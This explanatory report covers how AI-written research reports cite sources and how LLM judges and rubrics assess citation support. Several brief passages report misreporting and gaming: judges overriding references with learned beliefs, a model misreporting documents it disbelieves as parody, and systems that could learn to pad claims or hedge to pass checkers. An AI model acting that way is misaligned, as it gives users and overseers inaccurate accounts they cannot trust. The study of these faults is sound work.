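| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference | Candidate matches the swapped reference | Candidate gives the familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
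| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B, with reasoning | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

The last two columns break down the swapped-reference score. GPT-4o's errors were mostly rejections of candidates that matched the reference, apparently because they contradicted facts it had learned. Qwen-2.5-72B also accepted the familiar answer about three-quarters of the time, although the reference contradicted it. In a citation checker, this second error would let a true claim pass even though the cited page contradicts it.

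Lee and colleagues have good evidence that the judges' beliefs caused the errors. When they replaced the reference with the judge's own answer, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The drop was also smaller for questions about fast-changing facts, on which a model is likely to have weaker beliefs.

Telling the judge to rely only on the reference helped a little, reducing GPT-4o's drop on the SciQ questions with random swaps from 48.7 percentage points to 34.1. Asking it to reason first increased the drop to 66.2 points, because it used the reasoning to dispute the reference. When the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the judge wrote that the answer should be Shere Khan and marked the candidate answer that matched the reference as wrong.

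A random swap can be so absurd that a judge might reasonably suspect a mistake in the reference. With more plausible wrong answers, GPT-4o's score on SciQ fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, and GPT-5's from 99.4% to 98.1%. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset in the study, so this fault is not inevitable, though larger models within a family were not reliably better. The study covers only short reference answers, and a passage gives a judge more information than a name does.

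Plausible writing around a claim can have a similar effect. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges whether answers to questions about images were correct, so the image took the place of a source. Adding an ordinary explanation in favour of the answer lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected by an average of 12.7 percentage points, and adding the reasoning a model had produced along with the answer lowered it by 13.8 points.

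The judges also became more willing to accept right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Cai and colleagues found that most judges accepted more answers of both kinds, with no clear change in how well they told right from wrong. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Generic filler didn't make the judges more lenient, which suggests that the content of the explanation mattered. The text around a sentence in an AI-written report usually argues for the same conclusion, so a checker that reads the whole report may be more lenient.

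### Sources that contradict known facts

The same conflict arises in the systems that write the answers, and researchers test for it by altering the source. FaithEval, a benchmark that *aiXamine* (2025) uses, contains 4,992 pairs of questions and contexts, some of which state falsehoods, such as that wood is magnetic. The model should answer from the context even then. According to the summary of results in *HalluLens* (2025), models often reverted to common knowledge, and newer models were not necessarily more faithful to the context. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave models problems that required combining a counterfactual premise with facts learned in training, and the models often used only those facts.

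More recent results depend heavily on the set-up. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested models by telling them they had previously given a certain answer, then showing them a document that contradicted it. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time, Gemini 97.1% and Claude 94.2%. When the exchange ran over several turns, the rate fell to 84.0% for GPT-5.5 and 85.1% for Claude, but only to 96.0% for Gemini. Claude's rate also depended on how well it knew the answer, ranging from about 95% for the facts it knew least well to 72% for those it knew best.

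*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a larger effect for documents that oppose a view the model acquired in training. With a direct prompt, Claude Sonnet reported 66.7% of these documents faithfully, about 32 percentage points fewer than for documents that agreed with the view. When prompted to reason first, it reported only 10.3% faithfully. The model often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. Such suspicion can be useful in a research assistant, but someone who asks for a summary needs to know what the document contains, even if the summary then disputes it.

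By contrast, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) found almost no effect in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They gave nine open-weight models lists of Czech and Slovak facts to turn into sentences, then repeated the test with some names and dates swapped. Their main judge, Kimi K3, rated the sentences for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was only 0.05 lower for altered facts. A few outputs did show a conflict. For example, when given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year.

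Part of the explanation may be that the models hadn't learned many of these facts. When asked to sort the lists into true, altered and fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The judge may also account for the small remaining difference. Kimi scored sentences based on true facts 0.35 points higher than human raters did, and those based on altered facts 0.16 points higher. A different judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, measured a penalty of 0.18 for altered facts, more than three times Kimi's figure. With only that judge, Kochelka and colleagues could have mistaken its bias for a fault in the models that wrote the sentences.

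Altering a document can also make it harder to understand, which would lower scores even if the model had no beliefs about the subject. *MemoReason* (2026) addresses this by generating the real and fictitious versions of each document from the same template and asking the same questions about both. Models still did worse on the fictitious versions.

People rarely need a summary of a page that says wood is magnetic, but it is common for a page to be right where the model is wrong. *ParamMute* (2025) selects questions on which the retrieved page is right and the model's usual answer is wrong. On such questions, a model that answers from memory instead of the page will give readers a false answer, and a judge with the same false belief may approve it.

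### True details that the source lacks

Suppose the Elm Street bridge does carry 20,000 vehicles a day. The AI system's sentence about the closure is entirely true, but a reader who follows the citation won't find the traffic figure. Human writers also add facts that aren't in their source, as the journalist did with Blackpool's league position.

Many instructions for judges count a plausible but unsupported detail as an error. Under a prompt in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), a response fails if it contains a single claim that the document neither states nor directly entails, even if the claim is plausible or well known. The prompt doesn't penalise omissions. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a judge must label a true fact "hallucinated" if only outside knowledge supports it. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*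 (2026) has a similar rule for chatbots, but also accepts facts from earlier in the conversation.

A prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) is more lenient. Its rule is that a response is unfaithful only if it contradicts the context, or if it adds information when the task requires it to rely on the context, as in a summary. Otherwise the model may use its own knowledge, even when nobody can verify it. Under this rule, the traffic figure would be an error in a summary of the passage but acceptable in a general answer about the bridge.

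That distinction is reasonable for text without citations. But once the sentence links to the passage, readers will assume the figure came from there. They also can't distinguish it from a made-up figure just by reading the sentence. If a checker accepts the true figure based on background knowledge, readers can't tell from its verdict whether the link will help them verify it.

A strict rule may teach a system to leave out useful information. Calling every unsupported detail a hallucination also suggests that it is false. *LLMpedia* (2026) avoids this by having its judge label claims "insufficient" rather than "refuted" when the evidence doesn't address them. It reports that a judge without this rule overstates the number of false claims.

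*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for questions about geography, goes further by giving each claim two labels, one for where it came from and one for whether it is correct. A developer can use such labels to separate unsupported details that are correct from those that are not. A correct traffic figure needs a citation to the council's traffic count, while an invented one must be removed.

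## How much may the reader add to the source?

The sentence about 20,000 vehicles adds a fact that isn't in the Elm Street passage. *Inspectors found cracks in a third of the piers* also adds a small one, that two is a third of six, but hardly anyone would object to a reader supplying it. Almost every inference relies on something outside the source, so a checker that couldn't use any background knowledge would accept little more than word-for-word copies. Whoever writes the checker's instructions has to decide which additions to allow.

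### From word meanings to specialist knowledge

Word meanings are the least contested addition. Clark (2018), in *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?*, listed what a reader would have to know for each of about 20 items from the fifth RTE challenge. One item requires knowing that a river that floods overflows its banks, which needs no source. But near-synonyms can cause problems. In another item, the text described China blocking YouTube, and the claim called the block a ban. The official label was "yes", although Clark notes that China could block the site without officially banning it.

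Zaenen and colleagues let readers use calendars, but they aren't sure whether leap years and the order of the days of the week belong to language or to knowledge of the world. The claim about a third of the piers is an easy case of arithmetic, because both numbers come from one phrase about one bridge.

Sums are riskier when it is unclear what the numbers measure. In an example that Rashkin and colleagues made up to illustrate hard cases, the source gives 178 minutes for the theatrical edition of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 179 for *The Two Towers* and 201 for *The Return of the King*. The claim is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct (178 + 179 + 201 = 558), but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and has to assume that all three figures are for theatrical editions, because the source names the edition only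 for the first film. If one of the other figures came from a longer cut, 558 minutes would be the wrong length for the theatrical trilogy.

*Beyond Natural Language* (2026) describes a formal language for AI systems that do science. It uses two separate rules to support a paper's claim that one system beats another. A strict rule establishes only that one number is larger than the other. The second rule, which critics can challenge, states that the numbers measure the systems named in the claim. If an audit finds that the two results aren't comparable, the claim is no longer supported, even though one number is still larger than the other.

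A reader sometimes has to decide that two names refer to the same thing, and the first RTE challenge was inconsistent about this. One text described a farmer who had been in contact with cows suffering from BSE, "the so-called mad cow disease". The claim that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for mad cow disease was officially labelled "true". Another text quoted Kurt Cobain, the leader of the band Nirvana, and mentioned his "Teen Spirit" coda, but the claim that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana was labelled "false". Zaenen and colleagues ask why a reader may expand "BSE" but not "Teen Spirit", when BSE can also stand for the Bombay Stock Exchange or breast self-examination.

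The annotators could have defended the difference. The text about the farmer already equates BSE with mad cow disease, so the reader only has to expand an abbreviation. The text about Cobain doesn't state that "Teen Spirit" is a song, so the reader has to add that as well as the full title. But the challenge's definition allowed ordinary background knowledge and set no limit on how much a reader could use for one item.

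Common facts are harder still, because what is common depends on the reader. One of Clark's texts reports three major bombings in less than a week. The first killed 10 people in Babel province, south of Baghdad, the second killed more than 30 "in the capital", and the third killed and wounded many in Abu Ghraib. The claim is that three bombings in Iraq killed more than 40 people. The reader can easily add up the deaths, but the text never mentions Iraq. The reader has to know where Babel province and Abu Ghraib are, and that "the capital" means Baghdad and not Washington, which the text also mentions. Many people who followed the news from Iraq at the time would have known all this, but someone reading the text now might have to look it up.

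Readers differ more in their specialist knowledge. Zaenen and colleagues concede that a person who knows a lot about hippos might reasonably take any conflict with one to be an attack. Similarly, a structural engineer might be able to judge from the cracks and the closure that the Elm Street bridge was close to collapse. But if an AI system draws that conclusion and cites only the passage, most readers can't tell whether the conclusion is based on engineering knowledge or is a guess.

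### Writing out the missing premise

A reader who is unsure about an addition can write it out as a sentence and then ask who vouches for it. The experts who rejudged the RTE items for Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis took the first step when they noted premises that the texts lacked.

| Claim | What the reader adds | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors found cracks in a third of the piers. | Two is a third of six. | Anyone who can divide |
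| The trilogy runs for 558 minutes. | These three films make up the trilogy. | Any film guide |
| The trilogy runs for 558 minutes. | All three figures are for theatrical editions. | Nobody, until someone checks |
| Lorries were sent another way during the closure. | Lorries normally use the bridge, and they kept running. | Someone who knows the town |
| The bridge was close to collapse when it was shut. | Inspectors shut a bridge for cracks like these only when it is close to collapse. | An engineer, if anyone |

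According to a summary on lonepatient.top (2025), the VeriCoT method, by Feng, Weir and colleagues, turns each step of a language model's reasoning into formal logic and identifies the premises behind it. The premises can come from the source text, common sense or an earlier step. A logic solver then checks whether the step follows from them. The premises are also written in ordinary language, so people can look for baseless ones.

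That last check is essential because some premise will always make a claim follow. Anyone can add "If the passage is accurate, the bridge was close to collapse" and produce a valid argument. Someone other than the AI system must have good grounds for the premise.

A checker also has to stop writing out premises at some point. In an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise linking them. The tortoise then demands another premise to link that one, and so on without end. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars later argued that many inferences need no extra premise to be correct. "Montreal is north of New York, so New York is south of Montreal" is correct without one. A checker can likewise take word meanings and simple sums for granted and write out only the additions that could be false.

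### What Wikipedia allows

Wikipedia needs rules that volunteer editors can apply without a theory of inference. Its verifiability policy requires a citation for quotations and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, and the source must "directly support" the material. The no original research policy explains that a source does this if "the information is present explicitly in the source".

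Taken literally, that would rule out "a third of the piers". But the policy makes an exception for routine calculations, such as "adding numbers, converting units, or calculating a person's age", as long as editors agree that the result is correct and "a meaningful reflection of the sources". George Harrison's age at the release of his album should easily qualify. The length of the trilogy should qualify only if editors agree that the three figures are for the same edition. Wikipedia's *Counting and sorting are not original research*, an essay without the force of policy, extends the exception to counting, sorting and ranking.

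Comparisons are more restricted: "Editors should not compare statistics from sources that use different methodologies." An editor therefore shouldn't publish the difference between two such statistics, even if both numbers and the subtraction are correct.

Under the policy, an editor can state a familiar fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, without a citation because nobody is likely to object. This exemption doesn't permit the editor to combine a familiar fact with a source to reach a new conclusion. For primary sources, such as a witness's account or a laboratory's report of its own experiment, the policy also rules out anything that a reader couldn't verify "without further, specialized knowledge".

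Wikipedia is strictest about conclusions drawn from several sources. If one source states A and another states B, editors may "not join A and B together to imply a conclusion C" that neither mentions. They can publish such an argument only if a reliable source has already made it about the same topic. The ban also covers combining different parts of a single source.

In the policy's example, one sentence says that the United Nations' objective is to keep the peace, "but since its creation there have been 160 wars", which implies that the UN has failed. Another sentence gives the same two facts but uses "and" instead of "but" and adds "only" before the number, which implies that the UN has succeeded. A checker that splits each sentence into two claims could find a source for both claims and approve both sentences.

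### The word "see" in American legal writing

American lawyers often cite a court decision for something the court never stated, and they use signals to tell readers so. According to *The Indigo Book* (Sprigman, Romig and colleagues, 2023), a free guide to legal citation, a citation with no signal can mean that "the source makes the same assertion as the sentence it is supporting". "See" means that the source "does not directly state but clearly supports the proposition", so the reader has to infer the proposition from the source. "Cf." ("compare") marks support by analogy, and a writer who uses it should briefly explain the connection in brackets.

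*Bluebook Signals Explained* (Miller, 2026) illustrates the signals with the right of American prisoners to medical care. In *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976), the Supreme Court held that prison officers may not be deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's serious medical needs. A lawyer who restates this rule cites the case without a signal. A lawyer who claims that "It is important to provide prisoners with proper medical care" cites it with "see", because the court didn't discuss whether care was important but readers can easily infer that it thought so. A lawyer who wants to show that a broken leg is a serious medical need can use "cf." to cite a case about a broken arm.

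Wikipedia forbids most inferences, but lawyers make them and mark them with signals. Readers can tell from the signals roughly how far the writer has gone beyond the source, but not what premise the writer has added, unless the writer explains it. In the broken leg example, the premise is that a broken leg is at least as serious as a broken arm, and readers can judge that for themselves once they see the words "broken arm".

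Citation signals work only if writers and readers agree on what they mean, and often they don't. Tarlton Law Library's *Bluebook Legal Citation* calls "see" probably the most frequently used "(and abused)" signal. Its definition has also changed in the *Bluebook*, the standard American guide. Robbins (1999), in *Semiotics, Analogical Legal Reasoning, and the Cf. Citation*, reports that a 1958 edition used "see" when the reader had to infer the claim from the source, while the 1996 edition used it for direct support. The current edition has returned to the earlier meaning, so a reader has to know when a text was written to know what its "see" means.

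In 1997, the Supreme Court had to decide whether Cary Lambrix, who had been sentenced to death, could benefit from a later ruling. He could do so only if earlier cases had dictated that ruling. Justice Scalia observed that the ruling had cited just one case for its central conclusion, and had introduced it with "cf.", a signal that isn't used for a case that "controls" the result. The Court ruled against Lambrix. Robbins thinks the cited case arguably gave the ruling more support than the signal suggested.

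In *𝛿-Stance*, Gupta, Rice and O'Connor (2025) built AI training data from millions of examples of American judges citing earlier cases. They used the judges' signals to label how each case bears on the judge's argument. A checker trained on such labels could learn to give a more informative answer than "supported", but it would also learn from citations where the judge picked the wrong signal.

### What AI evaluation prompts allow

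Instructions for AI judges differ widely on how much a reader may add to the source. *GRACE* (2026) is among the strictest. Its judge decides whether a reader can derive the answer to a question from a passage alone, and the answer counts as grounded only if "every piece of information needed to verify the answer exists in the passage". Inferences are allowed, so an answer can presumably turn "two out of six" into "a third". But an answer that supplies an unstated assumption is not grounded. Read literally, this rule excludes even the fact that Abu Ghraib is in Iraq, unless the passage includes it.

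*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) sets conditions for arithmetic and enforces them with ordinary code, so that "no model can waive them". A numerical comparison must list its inputs, each with a value quoted from the evidence and the period it covers, and all the periods must match. A conversion needs both the amount and the conversion factor. Figures that meet these conditions may still not be comparable in other respects, such as how they were collected.

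Other prompts are looser. *RankJudge* (2026) accepts "reasonable inferences or synthesis across multiple context statements", even if no sentence states the result. *VAKRA* (2026) has an intermediate label, "partial", for claims that require "non-trivial common sense knowledge or reasoning" as well as the document. Readers can see from the label that the judge added something, but not what it added. Of these prompts, one in *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) comes closest to having the judge write out the missing premise. It lets the judge use outside knowledge when necessary, but the judge must "clearly distinguish between known facts and inferred information".

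Judges don't always follow such instructions, but one that has to list its additions at least gives a developer something to inspect.

### One conclusion from two sources

Suppose that the AI system has a second source, an invented road guide published by the council a year before the closure. It contains the sentence "Elm Street is the only bridge in town that lorries may use." The system puts this together with the passage and writes: *For 11 weeks, lorries could not use any bridge in town.*

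Neither source states this, but it nearly follows from the two together. The missing premise is that the council didn't let lorries onto another bridge in the meantime. A reader could easily miss this premise, but it isn't trivial, because a council that had just closed its only lorry route might well have opened another bridge to lorries.

The rules treat the claim differently. These are the most likely verdicts, assuming that each checker has both texts in front of it.

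| Rule | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's no original research policy | Not allowed | No source has published the conclusion. |
| Legal signals in *The Indigo Book* | Allowed after "see" | The signal tells readers that they have to make an inference. |
| *GRACE* | Not grounded | Neither text rules out a temporary lorry route. |
| *VAKRA* | Partial | The missing premise takes more than trivial common sense. |
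| *RankJudge* | Grounded | The prompt accepts synthesis across statements. |

Now suppose the passage also said that the council had kept lorries off every other bridge during the closure. That closes the gap, so *GRACE*'s judge should accept the claim. Wikipedia would still reject it if no publication had put the two facts together, because its rule is about who makes an argument as much as whether the argument is good.

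*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) takes a middle position. Its judge first looks for a single document that supports the claim. If there isn't one, it checks whether any two documents support it together. The judge is not allowed to use outside knowledge at either stage. On a strict reading, the original claim about lorries fails this test and the version without the gap passes.

Two sources can also seem to support a conclusion together when they don't. Wiki Education's *No original research continued*, a training page for new editors, gives a hypothetical example of one source on a company's pollution of a river and another on an endangered frog that went extinct there in 2003. These sources don't support the claim that the pollution contributed to the extinction, because neither says that the pollution harmed the frogs. That missing premise is practically the whole claim. The sources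 give a reason to investigate, but disease or a new predator could equally have killed the frogs.

Both cases differ from one in which several sources independently support the same conclusion. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026), which tests what AI agents remember about their users, accepts a conclusion that "an ordinary reader would draw from converging evidence", but not one that rests on a single weak signal. If three residents each wrote that they had seen lorries turned away from every bridge, each letter would make the claim more credible. By contrast, the passage and the road guide each supply half of the argument, so the argument fails if either is wrong.

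### Whose conclusion is it?

Wikipedia can ban new conclusions because its editors can wait for someone else to publish them. People use AI research agents partly to get conclusions that nobody has published yet, and some of the best come only from comparing sources. A human-written review of 102 articles on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that can bring severe storms to western Europe, found that some meteorologists had used the term for a current of dry air and others for the wider weather pattern. A reader could discover this by comparing the articles, even if none of them pointed it out.

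For *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools the same 102 articles and asked for a synthesis. Two experts, who didn't know which tool had written which text, found the syntheses largely accurate but not very insightful. Allowing AI systems only to restate their sources would not make them more insightful. Al Kalbani and colleagues also advise researchers to treat such a synthesis "as a list of claims to verify, not as a draft". Verifying the claims is much easier if the text separates those a reader can find on a cited page from those the system worked out.

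There is therefore a good case for AI research reports to mark conclusions of the second kind as their own, as the word "probably" did for the lorries' other route. When a conclusion depends on a missing premise, the report should state the premise too. Given the history of "see", plain words are safer than a code. The system could write: "The bridge was closed for 11 weeks, and a council guide from the previous year lists it as the only one open to lorries. Unless the council opened another route, lorries had no bridge to use in that time." Each half of the first sentence gets its own citation. The second needs none, because it contains the system's inference and the premise it depends on.

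Some additions should go unmarked, such as the fact that two is a third of six. If almost every inference adds something, a system that marked every addition would have to mark almost every sentence, and readers would soon ignore the marks. A mark is useful when the added premise could be false, or when the intended readers couldn't be expected to know it. By that standard, the claim about the film trilogy's length needs the words "assuming that all three figures are for theatrical editions", and the claim about Abu Ghraib's location may need a second citation.

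Marking also doesn't help with conclusions that a text only implies. The sentence about the UN and the 160 wars has no "therefore" to mark, because the word "but" implies the conclusion. To argue that the UN has failed, a system should state that conclusion and defend it.

The words "this suggests" should not excuse a weak inference either. If developers exempted every conclusion marked this way from checking, a system in training could learn to mark whatever it couldn't support. To avoid this, a checker could assess evidence and reasoning separately. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, does this, and its assessment of reasoning covers the assumptions a report states and whether its inferences are valid. Similarly, a checker could compare the statements about the closure and the road guide with their sources, while a second judge assesses whether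 they justify the conclusion about lorries.

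## What is partial support?

The Elm Street passage supports the closure in *The bridge, which carries 20,000 vehicles a day, was closed for 11 weeks*, but not the traffic figure. A checker limited to "supported" and "not supported" must either accept both or reject both, so many checkers have a third label, "partially supported". *The bridge was close to collapse when it was shut* can get the same label, because the passage describes cracks and a closure. But the two sentences have different faults and need different corrections.

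### Additions and overstatements

The traffic figure is an unsupported addition, a detail that does not appear in the source. The near-collapse is an overstatement, a stronger version of the passage's point that the damage was serious enough to close the bridge.

An editor can delete "which carries 20,000 vehicles a day" and keep an accurate sentence, but deleting "close to collapse" leaves no sentence worth keeping, so the editor has to use weaker words, such as "damaged", or find an engineer's report that justifies the stronger ones. Overstatements are also harder for readers to catch. A reader who checks the passage for the traffic figure will see that it isn't there, but one who checks for the near-collapse will find inspectors, cracks and a closure, and may take these as confirmation.

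A small change of wording can leave a claim only partly supported. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary in which GPT-3.5 changed a "likely" break-in to a computer network into a "highly likely" one. In another summary, one of four alleged masterminds of a terrorist attack became "the" mastermind. The model is long obsolete, but a hurried human editor could make either change.

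Whether a claim overstates its source or adds to it depends on how we describe the source's point. If the point is how badly the bridge was damaged, saying that it nearly collapsed is an overstatement. The same claim is an addition if the point is how close the bridge came to falling down, which the passage doesn't mention. "Likely" and "highly likely" are easier to classify because both are on one scale.

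### Splitting a sentence into sub-claims

To find out which part of a sentence lacks support, a checker can split the sentence into sub-claims. For the sentence about the traffic, it would work like this:

1. Separate the statements that could be true or false independently of each other. These are "The bridge carries 20,000 vehicles a day" and "The bridge was closed for 11 weeks".
2. Turn each into a stand-alone claim by replacing "the bridge" with "the Elm Street bridge".
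3. Compare each sub-claim with the passage, which supports the closure and doesn't mention traffic.
4. Combine the verdicts. One of the two sub-claims has support, so the sentence is partially supported, and the checker can report that the traffic figure is the problem.

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, builds a similar check into a system that summarises several documents at once. The system tests whether the cited text entails each summary sentence as a whole, then splits the sentence and tests every fact in it to catch an extra clause that the first test can miss. The system tries to repair any sentence that fails either test, and drops it if the repair fails.

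Nobody has settled how finely to split a sentence. A program that splits more finely could divide the same sentence into five sub-claims: Elm Street has a bridge, vehicles use it, 20,000 of them use it each day, it was closed, and the closure lasted 11 weeks. The passage supports three of these, or four if the checker accepts that vehicles use the bridge. The finer split raises the supported share from 50% to 60% or 80%, although the sentence is the same. A developer who rewarded a model for this share could train it to pad its sentences with trivial facts. Requiring support for every sub-claim avoids this problem, because the traffic figure is unsupported under either split.

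Splitting can also remove context that a sub-claim needs. The sentence "A council spokesman claimed that the last repairs would be finished by June" matches the passage word for word. If a program reduces it to "The last repairs will be finished by June", the checker will reject it, even though the AI system copied the source exactly. Restoring context can also introduce errors. In a report about two bridges, a program may replace "it" with the name of the wrong bridge, and the checker will then judge a claim that the AI system never made.

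Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, guarded against this by having GPT-4o-mini write every sub-claim twice, once from its sentence alone and once with context from the rest of the article. Judges could see both versions. Guan stores a word-for-word quotation separately from each extracted claim, so a faulty rewrite can't alter the evidence.

### When every part has support

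A text can mislead even when the source supports each of its sub-claims. For example, the passage supports both sentences in "The bridge reopened on Monday. Inspectors found cracks in two of its piers," but their order suggests that the inspectors found the cracks after the reopening.

A connecting word can do the same, as "but" does in the sentence about the UN and the 160 wars. "A council spokesman claimed that the last repairs would be finished by June, so the bridge reopened on Monday" splits into two supported sub-claims, but neither contains the causal link that "so" adds. The checker could treat that link as a third sub-claim, or test the whole sentence as well as its parts, as Guan does. Testing sentences one at a time still wouldn't catch the misleading order in the first example, because the false impression comes from two sentences together.

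Omissions are harder to detect. "The Elm Street bridge is open again after 11 weeks" is fully supported, but it leaves out that some repairs are unfinished, which a lorry driver might want to know. In a subtler case from B and colleagues, a news article's report that a woman had been married to an alleged gunman for almost ten years was summarized as her having *known* him for almost ten years. She must have known him for at least that long, but readers of the summary will think she had known him for only that long.

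A source can entail a claim that leaves out most of what the source contains, so splitting the claim into smaller parts will not reveal what is missing. The checker has to start from the source and look for omitted information that would change how a reader understands the claim.

### How much support is enough?

Researchers differ widely on how much credit to give a sentence that a checker finds partly supported.

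*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim fully supported only if the quotes cited for it support every point it makes. If the quotes support at least one point but not all of them, the claim is partially supported.

*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rubric from an earlier benchmark. A statement is fully supported if the source supports "most information" in it, though the next line restricts this to statements "almost identical" to parts of the source. A statement is partially supported if the source covers more than half of it, but in the rubric's example the source supports exactly half, one of two key points. A sentence with two supported points out of three could therefore be labelled fully or partially supported, depending on which line the judge follows. The partial label also covers statements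 in which a small portion *contradicts* the source, so a judge can give the same score to a statement with a detail the source doesn't mention and a statement with a detail it contradicts.

B and colleagues asked human raters to mark "support" if a source sentence backed "some or all" of a summary sentence. In their example, the summary lists poaching, habitat destruction, illegal fishing and pollution as threats to sea turtles. The source sentence backs only pollution, but raters may still mark it as support. This rule suited their goal of finding source sentences that bear on a summary, since other sentences might cover the remaining threats, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether a citation is sufficient.

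Other researchers score support numerically. In *MAVIS*, a benchmark for answering questions about images, Song, Park and Kim (2026) give each sentence 1, 0.5 or 0 for support and average the scores over the answer. Walden and colleagues score each sub-claim from −1 to 1, where negative scores mean the evidence counts against it. Their scale therefore separates sub-claims that the evidence contradicts from those it doesn't address, which score about 0.

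These are the most likely verdicts on the sentence about the traffic and the closure:

| Rubric | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Partially supported |
| Wang and colleagues, automatic judge | Partially supported, worth 0.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, human raters | No support, worth 0 |
| B and colleagues | Support |
| Song and colleagues | 0.5 |
| Walden and colleagues | About 0 for the traffic and 1 for the closure |

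Wang and colleagues appear twice because they told the human raters who checked their judge to count partial support as none.

Walden and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge about 150,000 sub-claims from 1,485 Wikipedia articles about people. In the sample they plotted, most scores were close to 0 or 1. Much of the partial support in whole sentences therefore probably comes from combining supported details with unsupported ones, and it disappears once a program splits the sentences into sub-claims. In the same sample, 26.5% of the sub-claims in the body of the articles scored 0 or less against their cited sources, although the study could check only sources that were freely available online.

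Because rubrics differ, a single percentage for "supported claims" can be hard to interpret. Many studies therefore report a strict rate, the share of claims with full support, and a lenient rate, the share with at least partial support. If a source fully supports four claims out of ten, partly supports five and doesn't support one, the strict rate is 40% and the lenient rate is 90%. Counting each partial verdict as half gives an average of 65%, but averaging hides how much of the support is partial. An answer with every sentence partly supported scores 50%, as does one with half its sentences fully supported and the rest unsupported.

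### Adding up the parts

A system that gets most sub-claims right can still produce many paragraphs that contain an error. Suppose a paragraph contains ten sub-claims, each 95% likely to be right. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For 20 sub-claims, it is about 36%. To get all the sub-claims in a ten-claim paragraph right 95% of the time, a system would have to get each one right about 99.5% of the time.

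Real errors are seldom independent, because a system that misreads a page may get several details wrong at once. If the errors always occurred together, 95% of the paragraphs would have no errors. If no paragraph contained more than one error, only 50% would have none, because each of the ten sub-claims would be wrong in a different 5% of the paragraphs. The true figure can be anywhere between these limits.

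The same calculation applies to a checker's mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported sub-claims, independently of one another, it will reject at least one sub-claim in about 40% of fully supported paragraphs with ten sub-claims. A low strict rate for long texts may therefore be partly due to checker errors.

Walden and colleagues combined support scores both by averaging and by multiplying when they traced claims in the introductions of Wikipedia articles through the body to the cited sources. Nine scores of 1 and one of 0 have an average of 0.9 but a product of 0. Multiplying is thus close to requiring support for every part, while averaging gives credit for the parts that have it. The product of such scores is not a probability, though, because a score of 0.5 means partial support, not a 50% chance of being right.

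Most introductions couldn't pass any version of this test. For 82% of the claims, the supporting sentences in the body had no citations the researchers could follow. The rest scored only 0.41, even with averaging at both steps.

### Fourteen models and 222 clinical questions

Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published the most detailed of these studies in September 2026. They wanted to know whether a clinician could check an AI system's answer without opening another document. Each claim in the answer was supposed to come with a word-for-word quotation that proved it.

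The researchers had a model write 222 questions from 74 subsections of four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each subsection, it wrote one question asking for a fact, one about an invented patient, and one about how to discuss a treatment. A retrieval model then chose the relevant guideline sections, and all 14 models under test received the same ones. The researchers told these models to answer in two or three short sentences and attach a short quotation to every claim.

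The answers then went through a series of checks:

1. A program split each answer into sentences, and a model picked out those that made a clinical claim.
2. The program checked whether each claim had a citation.
3. It searched for the quotation in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting and for an ellipsis.
4. A judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared the claim with the remaining quotations and labelled it fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted.

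The judge also saw the question, because a question can identify the patient the claim is about, but could not count it as evidence. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases themselves and mostly agreed with the judge.

Here are the results for eight of the models, as percentages of all their claims. The last column adds the claims for which a later search found the missing evidence.

| Model | Word-for-word quote | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after search |
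|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
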